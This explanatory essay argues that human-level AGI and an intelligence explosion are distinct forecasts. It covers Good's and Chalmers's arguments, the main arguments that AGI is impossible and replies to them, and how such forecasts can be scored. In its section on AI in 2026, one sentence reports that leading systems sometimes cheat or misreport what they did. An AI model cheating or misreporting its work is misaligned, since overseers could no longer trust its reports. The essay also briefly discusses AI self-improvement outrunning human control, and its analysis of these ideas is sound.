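# Human-level AGI and the Singularity as separate forecasts, and what follows if human-level AGI is never reached

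## The two forecasts and where they come from

Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a forecast about what machines will be able to do, namely that some artificial system, or a set of systems working together, will one day do virtually every cognitive task at least as well as a human. The Singularity is a forecast about the pace of change. Roughly, it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will start to improve AI, and that progress will then outrun human control or understanding. People tend to accept or reject the two forecasts together. If human-level AGI never arrives, does that also rule out the Singularity? Would it mean we are safe?

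Whether the Singularity could happen without human-level AGI depends largely on the definition. Writers have given the word "Singularity" at least four meanings, and not all of them require a machine with human-level abilities. Computer viruses already do serious harm without matching the full range of human abilities, so some risks from software could remain even if neither forecast came true.

### Models, agents and general ability

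An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, a computer adjusts a huge set of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large body of examples or score well on tasks that a computer can grade. The best-known models today are large language models, which are first trained to predict text. A model on its own only turns an input into an output. An agent is a model that other software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as searching the web or running code, receives the result, and picks the next action, until it finishes the job or stops without finishing it.

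Some systems are very strong but very narrow. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned without any human games by playing itself millions of times, and within days it could beat earlier versions of AlphaGo that had already beaten the best human players. This rapid self-improvement was limited to Go.

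General ability lets a person learn something in one field and use it in another. Human-level AGI would have this ability across virtually every cognitive task, so a system that outdid every living mathematician but could not learn to manage an office would not qualify. Other definitions of AGI use different thresholds. A system that exceeds human level has still reached it. An AI system that falls short is a sub-AGI system, however strong it is at particular tasks. Superintelligence is intelligence far above that of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests that it would be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

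All of these terms concern what a system can do, not whether it is conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that denying that machines could be conscious is no reason to doubt either human-level AI or an intelligence explosion. Chess programs, for example, already pursue a goal competently, and we can tell that they do without settling whether they have experiences.

### Good's argument

Most later writers start from an argument by the British statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in four steps:

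1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Chalmers spells out the short step from 2 to 3. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then humans are able to design a machine that good. But the machine is a better designer than any human, so it can design something better than the best humans could design, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep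 it under control".

The argument establishes, at most, that each machine could build a better one, not how much better or how soon. If the first successor gained 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later gain were half the one before, the machines would keep improving forever without gaining more than 20 points in total. "Unquestionably" is therefore too strong, and much of the modern debate is about whether the gains would shrink or grow.

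Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine that far surpasses every human at everything intellectual. It does not cover a machine that only equals a human, so anyone who predicts an explosion from human-level AGI must also show that machines would soon go from equaling humans to surpassing them.

An earlier version of the idea uses a different threshold. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) placed the explosion at the point when a machine is "good enough" that people can use it to design a better one. Read literally, this threshold requires only one skill. A machine might be good enough at designing machines but still poor at much else, although Good also predicted that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race,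 and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good's forecasts have a mixed record. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also thought the first one would probably incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading models are very large artificial neural networks.

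### Four meanings of "Singularity"

The word "Singularity", which Good did not use for his intelligence explosion, goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that von Neumann had talked of technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge took up the term in 1983 and made it widely known a decade later.

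Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because humans cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. He thought science fiction writers had felt this first, because they tried to extrapolate technology in detail and kept reaching a future they could not imagine. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity. He reads von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress, which alone would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He also argues that speed alone would bring little insight, asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand dog years, would ever arrive at a human thought. AI is only one of the routes to superhuman minds that he describes, and some of the others do not require it. He said he would be surprised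 if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he forecast has a few years left.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean something more gradual. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a future period in which technological change becomes so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil attributes this change to a long exponential trend, which he traces back through biological evolution, rather than to any single machine. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century should bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its opening years. He expects people to merge with their technology along the way.

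The third meaning is Good's feedback loop, in which each generation of machines designs the next. Chalmers treats this as the core meaning of "singularity", whether or not computers also get faster or any quantity goes to infinity.

Infinity belongs to the mathematical meaning. A quantity that doubles every year grows very fast, but it is finite in any year one cares to name. Some kinds of growth do worse than that, and Chalmers quotes an example from 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that human-equivalent AIs take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months and the next three months:

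2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

On paper, the speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. Physics forbids this, and Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes it will literally happen. Modellers expect their equations to stop fitting before the infinite point. Ord also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, so even extremely explosive progress need not be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil says that his growth rates stay finite.

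These meanings can conflict. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, Yudkowsky sorts writers on the subject into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and himself). The three support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's smooth curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, who holds that nobody can predict past that point. They also contradict Good's school, which expects the curve to bend sharply upwards once machines do the research.

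The confusion has not gone away. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity", but described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is close to Kurzweil's meaning. A month earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had considered something closer to Good's. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet", which could be true even if Altman's claim is too.

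### Pace and destination

Recent research mostly avoids the word "Singularity" and defines the intelligence explosion by its speed. The working definition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. At ten times today's pace, for instance, a year of progress would take about five weeks. Chan and Winter wrote the paper with colleagues including OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

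Their proposed mechanism is the automation of AI research, in which AI systems design, test and build better AI systems. Each improvement adds to the effective research workforce, which then produces even better systems. Similar loops already exist. For example, better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. The difference would be how much of the work AI does. The more research tasks it takes over from humans, the more of the process each advance speeds up. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved system for research almost immediately, whereas getting new hardware from factories usually takes years.

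This definition specifies how fast AI advances but not how capable it becomes. The paper does expect an explosion to produce highly capable or superhuman systems very quickly, but it allows that they might be superhuman in some domains, such as certain fields of science, and not in others, such as handling physical objects. It also acknowledges that an explosion is hard to define precisely. Saying that months of work contained "years of advances" requires a measure of progress, and it is unclear how such a measure should weigh doing the same task with less computing power against doing a task that was impossible before. Two observers could therefore look at the same six months and disagree about whether an explosion had taken place.

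Even so, the definition lets us separate two ideas that Good treated as one. In the *process sense*, an intelligence explosion is any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In the *endpoint sense*, it is a rapid run of improvement, with each generation of AI building the next, that ends in superintelligence. If automated research made five years of progress in four months and then stalled, leaving systems that were excellent at programming and mathematics but unreliable at much else, that would be an explosion only in the process sense. If superintelligence instead arrived after sixty years of steady work, there would be no explosion in either sense, even though the machines would be just as capable as if there had been one that ended in superintelligence.

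Anyone who denies that human-level AGI will ever arrive must therefore also deny an explosion in the endpoint sense, because superintelligence includes human-level ability and more. They could still accept an explosion in the process sense, which depends on whether systems with serious gaps could take over enough of the research to speed it up so drastically.

### AI in December 2026

The strongest AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, but their abilities remain uneven. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work there that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according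 to Fortune (2026). The best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. But they sometimes cheat or misreport what they did, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. On November 17 the research institute Epoch AI published a test of six models on its own staff's real work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities, but none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In September Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automated research had not yet reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion, but that the newest systems were probably getting close.

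## What it would mean never to reach human-level AGI

Whether anyone will ever build human-level AGI depends partly on which humans a machine has to match, and at what. Machines already meet one published standard, but they could fall short of a stricter one for centuries, even if they came to do most of the world's work in that time.

### Which humans, and which tasks?

People use "human level" for at least four thresholds, and a system could pass one while failing another.

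| Threshold | What the system must match | What would keep "never" true |
|---|---|---|
| An average person | An ordinary adult at ordinary mental tasks | A lasting gap in a basic ability, such as remembering last week |
| All cognitive tasks | Competent humans at virtually every mental task, including skilled ones | A lasting gap in a few important tasks |
| The best expert in every field | The top mathematician, the top negotiator, the top novelist and so on | One field in which the best human stays ahead |
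| All jobs | Workers in every occupation, including plumbers and nurses | Robots that stay clumsy or expensive |

An average person cannot plan a heart operation, so a machine that only matched the average person would fall well short of doing every cognitive task as well as the people who do it for a living. No human would pass any of the other three tests.

Human-level AGI concerns only cognitive tasks, so it could arrive long before machines can do every job, including physical work. AI researchers in surveys expect the two at very different dates. Some descriptions of machine intelligence include physical tasks as well. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". The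 later "coffee test" requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee, which a system without a body can't do however well it thinks.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned something close to the average-person threshold into a score that compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. They gave equal weight to ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Much stronger models have come out since, so 57% does not describe today's best systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*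 (2026) points out that the definition does not settle whether a system passes by performing well when someone prompts it, or must also act on its own.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* a few months later, argued that it does. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, Chen and colleagues look for the kind of evidence we use to judge other people, in three increasingly demanding tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make. Leading language models had already met the first two, and Chen and colleagues argue that general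 intelligence does not require the third.

This is a reasonable way to use the word "intelligent". Someone who can no longer form new memories after a brain injury is still intelligent, and we do not expect anyone to be good at everything. But it does not follow that current systems can do virtually every cognitive task as well as a human. An assistant who forgot every conversation overnight might be brilliant and still unable to run a six-month project. So Chen and colleagues could be right that general intelligence is already here, even if human-level AGI is not.

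### Uneven ability

A single overall score can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, and that this "amnesia" would severely limit it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore requires sufficient ability in every domain, and recalculates the total under different kinds of average, some of which penalise weak scores more heavily. If a system scores 100% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth, its ordinary average is 91%. Its geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is 79%. Its harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, is 53%. Choosing between these averages means judging how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another.

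Because its abilities are uneven, an AI system could also surpass human level without ever being at it. Suppose a system scores 500 at mathematics, 300 at programming and 60 at learning from months of experience, where 100 is human performance at each task. By the time its learning reaches 100, it scores 2,000 at mathematics and 900 at programming. It was never equal to humans at everything, because it went straight from having one serious weakness to being far better than people at almost everything. Someone who had predicted that AI would never be *at* human level would be literally right, but that shouldn't reassure anyone. Surpassing a level counts as reaching it, so this system reached human-level AGI when its last important gap closed.

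Suppose its learning had stalled permanently at 95 while everything else kept improving. This system would never reach human-level AGI if learning from experience is too important to count as an exception under "virtually every task". A permanent weakness at describing the taste of wine presumably wouldn't matter. For decades the two systems might look almost the same from outside. A sub-AGI system like this could still be the most powerful technology ever built. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can engineer pandemics and AI that can attack critical infrastructure among the kinds that could come before AGI.

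Other software might also compensate for an ability that a model lacks. Developers already give models long documents because the models cannot store memories, and search tools because they recall facts unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality, which breaks down when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. They may be right about particular workarounds, but if human-level AGI is defined by what a system can do, it does not matter how the system does it. A language model that is mediocre at chess can download a chess engine and beat any human. Similarly, a set of systems without anything a psychologist would call memory might complete the six-month project by keeping excellent notes.

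### Is AGI a usable milestone?

In May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the view, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, that the threshold is not worth arguing about. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because it was obvious whether it had gone off and because it changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

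Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in each of the main ways to define AGI. Some definitions are based on AI's impact, such as OpenAI's from 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test of the AI could settle the matter. Others are based on how the system works inside, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, which is very hard to observe. Most are based on scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, which developers can raise without making anything more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement that it has built AGI should not change the plans of businesses or governments, which should pay more attention to how AI spreads through the economy.

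At least one contract seems to have moved in this direction. The blogger natlikethat reports in *Why there is no AGI* that Microsoft and OpenAI have dropped a clause that let OpenAI's board end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that AGI had arrived. They replaced it with a fixed date in 2032.

We think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AGI makes a poor trigger for action. The concept is still meaningful, because a blurred boundary can have clear cases on both sides. Tokyo is clearly a city, even though there is no exact population at which a town becomes one. If the arrival of AGI should not by itself change anyone's plans, then neither should the news that it will never arrive, even for people who find that news reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability (the tasks it can do) from its power (what people allow it to affect). A sub-AGI system in charge of an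 electricity grid could have more power than an AGI that can only answer questions.

### Four grounds for "never"

Someone who expects that human-level AGI will never arrive could have any of four reasons:

- It is impossible in principle. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, argues that human thought is not a process that any ordinary digital computer could carry out.
- It is possible but impracticable, because it would take more data, computing power or time than anyone will ever have.
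- People choose not to build it, through law, treaty or loss of interest.
- A catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys the civilisation that would have built it.

These would lead to very different futures. If AGI is impossible in principle, no one will ever build it. A choice not to build it limits only the people who keep making that choice, so it has to hold in every country and every decade, including decades when building AGI may have become cheap. A catastrophe would be about the worst way for the forecast to come true. So if a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI never arrives, we can't tell whether that is good or bad news until we know how the 20% divides among the four. They also differ in whether they would prevent an intelligence explosion. And they can combine. If AGI is so hard that it takes three hundred years of research, a war could end the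 attempt at any time in those years.

Most published arguments for "never" concern the first two grounds. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the case against language models into five types, which hold that human-level language is (1) beyond any computer, (2) computable but only with absurd amounts of computation, (3) impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, (4) too complex for this kind of model to represent, or (5) not a computational process at all. He finds that a surprising number of these arguments, including some that sound more sweeping, are about learnability once stated precisely. Arguments about learnability support "impracticable" rather than "impossible". Even if an argument of the fourth type is correct, a different kind of model might be able to represent human-level language.

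### The intractability proof

The most ambitious argument that human-level AGI is impracticable is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program could in principle reproduce it. But they argue that finding such a program through machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations involved that no real project could supply them.

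They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how humans behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She also faces a very low bar. With some reasonable probability, she must find a program *A* such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in *s*. If 2 out of 10 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing at random succeeds 20% of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin, ε(*n*), that does not shrink too quickly as the length *n* of the situation's description grows.

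The proof that she will fail has four steps:

1. There is a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive samples of inputs and outputs from an unknown source, with a promise that either some small, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance. You have to work out which. An earlier proof established that this is intractable.
2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia did have an efficient learning method.
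3. Give her method the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance. If it finds a program that beats chance on new samples, the source is predictable. If it keeps failing, the source is not.
4. Her method would then solve an intractable problem efficiently, which is a contradiction. So she cannot have such a method.

The result in step 1 depends on assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Step 3 has a more serious problem, which Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source, including one that scrambles its outputs like a cipher. A method could learn human behaviour very well without being able to break ciphers, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there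 would be no contradiction.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The same proof then shows that no machine can feasibly learn to label them, but neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. These tasks are learnable because the data have structure and some learning methods suit that structure. Human behaviour has structure too. For example, people's recorded chess moves have to follow the rules of chess.

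To repair the proof, someone would first have to define human behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it, and then show that it contains patterns of the unlearnable kind. Pointing out that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher, may not be enough, because they usually need pen and paper for that, and learning may become much easier if the data include what they wrote down. Guerzhoy's reply defeats the proof but leaves its conclusion open, and he does not claim to have proved that human-level AI *is* learnable.

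Even if the proof were sound, the theorem also would not directly apply to human-level AGI. Dr. Ingenia has to imitate people, but a system can do a task at least as well as a human without doing it the way a human would. Chess engines, for example, beat people by playing moves that no person would find.

### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a broader claim, which they call "modal and universal": no machine will ever achieve AGI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

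1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a brain and body in constant exchange with a changing natural and social world.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which makes samples of their past behaviour an unreliable guide to their future.
3. So nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of human intelligence, whether by writing equations or by training a neural network.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models, so no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

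We can grant step 1, but step 2 needs explanation. In an ergodic process, what happens to one case over a long time matches the average over many cases. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example where this fails, a gamble that multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Across many players, the average gain is 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who keeps going will win about as often as they lose, and one win plus one loss multiplies their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, players end up with about $13,000 on average, but the typical player has about 50 cents.

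This gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code can model it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then non-ergodicity alone is not enough to establish their conclusion. Their argument also requires that human behaviour lack the kind of stable regularities a learning system could pick up, which they assert without proving.

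The move from step 2 to step 3 has another weakness. In standard learning theory, good performance in training guarantees good performance later only if the later data come from the same source. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the real world keeps producing situations unlike the training data, so the guarantee does not hold. But a system may still succeed without it. People also face new situations, and Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond well to them without preparation. As materialists, they accept that at least one physical object, the human brain, can do this.

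Much then depends on how good a model has to be to count as "adequate". Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, examined the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book and found that they were in effect asking for a perfect emulation of the brain. Human-level AGI does not need that. Human drivers make mistakes, so a self-driving car can make mistakes and still match them. A machine also does not have to work like a brain to do what a brain does. Rapaport cites the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

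This also weakens their reply to the objection that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system. They respond that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. We agree that nobody will measure it, but hardly any AI developer is trying to.

Rapaport also separates two meanings of "cannot". It might mean that no known mathematical method can model a complex system, or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim for their "never", but he finds that their evidence supports only the weaker one. They offer no proof like Alan Turing's, which showed that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They rely on the authority of famous physicists to dismiss the possibility of a revolution in mathematics. In their 2026 paper, they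 say that their thesis is compatible with the brain being simulable in principle, because they deny that anyone could obtain the necessary models in practice. That puts their position closer to "impracticable" than their talk of mathematical impossibility suggests.

### What the results of 2026 change

In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that a computer can check. These results pose a difficulty for both arguments. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training data, and they attribute high benchmark scores partly to models having already seen the answers. But the training data could not have included proofs of theorems that nobody had yet proved. Landgrebe and Smith also complain that confident writing sways the people who grade AI, but it has no effect on a program that checks proofs.

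Van Rooij and colleagues say that their theorem applies to substantial parts of human thought, including reasoning and problem solving, and that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy". But a decoy that settles open mathematical problems is doing some real problem solving. If they replied that it does not solve them as a human would, their thesis would become one about human-likeness, which human-level AGI does not require.

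The evidence from programming is less clear. Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that some models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers raise scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting solutions that worked, so it is hard to tell from the audit alone whether the scores were too high or too low.

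Practical use is better evidence than a damaged benchmark. By May 2026, AI was writing most of the approved code at Anthropic. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that language models are very effective at programming when people review the output carefully.

None of this refutes the claim that human-level AGI will never be reached. Mathematics and programming are unusual because a computer can often check the answer, so a model can be trained on an enormous number of problems with each attempt marked right or wrong. No similar check exists for raising a child or calming a dispute between colleagues. Epoch AI found in November that no leading model met its standard for an employee, which fits the view that open-ended work is harder for these systems. One version of Landgrebe and Smith's view is therefore still defensible, namely that systems trained on past data will keep failing at some open-ended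 tasks. That is an uncertain prediction about engineering rather than a mathematical proof.

### How to score a "never"

Building human-level AGI even once would refute the claim that nobody ever will. Nothing we could observe would confirm the claim, because however many years pass without AGI, it might still arrive later. A valid proof that AGI is impossible would settle the question in advance, but nobody has one. Human extinction would also come close to settling it.

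The passage of time without AGI can still make "never" more likely. Suppose someone gives "never" a 50% chance and spreads the other 50% evenly over the next hundred years. If fifty years pass without AGI, half of that second 50% is ruled out, and the probability of "never" rises to 50 / (50 + 25), or about 67%. If they had also given some probability to AGI arriving in later centuries, the probability of "never" would rise more slowly and would not reach 100% on any date.

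A forecast needs a deadline to be scored as right or wrong. The Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* has one in its title. It also predicts that AGI will "still not be imminent" on that day, which is harder to score because people could disagree about what was imminent even in 2030. Hendrycks and colleagues came closer to a fully testable forecast in October 2025, when they called a 100% score on their own test unlikely within the next year. Their forecast has both a threshold and a date, although graders might still award different scores.

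The threshold has to stay fixed as well. Chen and colleagues complain about hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", always predicting failure just beyond whatever AI has recently achieved. Sceptics can avoid this charge by naming the tasks and the year in advance. But believers can move the threshold too, by lowering it until an existing system passes, so a forecast that AGI *will* arrive by 2030 needs the same two details.

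## Which claim follows from which

Ruling out human-level AGI also rules out an intelligence explosion in the endpoint sense, but not in the process sense. The absence of an explosion in either sense would not show that human-level AGI is out of reach. People often treat the two forecasts as one, perhaps because the best-known philosophical argument for superintelligence includes human-level AI as a step.

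### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses three labels. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++* is superintelligence. His argument has three premises, each with a name:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters).
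3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Conclusion: there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

"Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means roughly the sum of the two. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a general loss of interest would count, but the difficulty of the task would not. If engineers worked on human-level AI for a thousand years in good conditions and failed because the problem was too hard, the first premise would be false.

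These time scales are generous, so the argument as formally stated is mostly about whether AI++ will arrive rather than how quickly. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. If AI came in 2090, AI+ in 2120 and AI++ in 2150, his conclusion would be true even if no one ever saw years of progress happen in months.

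To support the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. He bases the second premise on the fact that people can usually improve software soon after writing it. He admits that some methods can't be improved in this way, since a better brain emulation, for example, is only a more faithful copy of the same brain.

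The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, multiplying intelligence by 100 takes 49 generations. That is about half a century at a year per generation, but less than a year at a week per generation. The thesis does not specify how long a generation takes, so Chalmers separately assumes that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains.

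### The main replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers. He counted seven of the respondents as wholehearted sceptics, only three of whom engaged with his premises in detail. Awret's *Introduction* (2012) matches many of the critics to the premises they reject.

Most objections were to the first premise. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is computational, and others argued that intelligence needs a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that the argument does not equate intelligence with computation, and that if bodies and cultures matter, engineers can supply them. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suspected that the brain is too complex to emulate. Chalmers responded with his time scale, based on what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates", which allowed one century to simulate the cells and their connections, another for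 any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a problem for the argument from evolution. Only creatures whose ancestors evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, so we would find that it evolved here even if it almost never evolved anywhere. They thought the argument could still be defended, but Chalmers then relied mainly on brain emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

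The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the third premise, arguing that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument already requires every gain to be at least a fixed size. That is correct, but someone who expects shrinking gains will instead deny that such a series of machines can exist. Chalmers thought his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he regretted that no commentator had focused on it.

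A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a good test of the thesis. A superteacher is someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers's explanation is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that human brains limit how far the process can go. Someone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing machines is different. Plausible differences include a designer's ability to change the machine's "brain" and to copy the result, but these are engineering facts that Good's argument doesn't include.

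In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz (2013) complained that Chalmers's argument proves "both too much and too little". He reasoned that if superintelligence is likely, superintelligent beings have probably already created many simulated people, and we are probably among them. Our creators would destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, in huge batches, and pose little danger to whoever ran them. In any case, the destruction of humanity is a defeater, so it would not contradict his conclusion.

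Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) separates the two forecasts most clearly. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects an intelligence explosion because he thinks its assumptions about growth are far too strong. Agreeing with him is therefore no reason to doubt human-level AGI.

### Rejecting the first premise

Someone who expects that human-level AGI will never arrive may still agree with Chalmers. Two of the four grounds for "never" are a choice not to build it and a catastrophe that ends the attempt. Chalmers counts both as defeaters, and his conclusion only concerns what will happen if there are no defeaters. Someone who expects a nuclear war in 2060 to end the attempt can therefore accept his whole argument.

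A person who thinks AGI is impossible or impracticable is more likely to reject the first premise, but might still accept it, because Chalmers's *AI* only has to match an average human. A machine could do that and still fall short of human-level AGI.

If someone rejects the first premise, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Similarly, if a fingerprint turns out to belong to somebody else, the case against a suspect may fail, yet the suspect may still be guilty. Logicians call the mistake of inferring innocence from the failed case the argument from fallacy. Someone might reject the first premise only because they find the arguments from emulation and evolution weak, or because they expect human-level AI to take two thousand years. In either case, superintelligence could still arrive eventually.

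The claim that nobody will ever build AI at or above human level does rule out superintelligence, but only because superintelligence (Chalmers's "AI++") is by definition above human level. The inference doesn't depend on Chalmers's argument.

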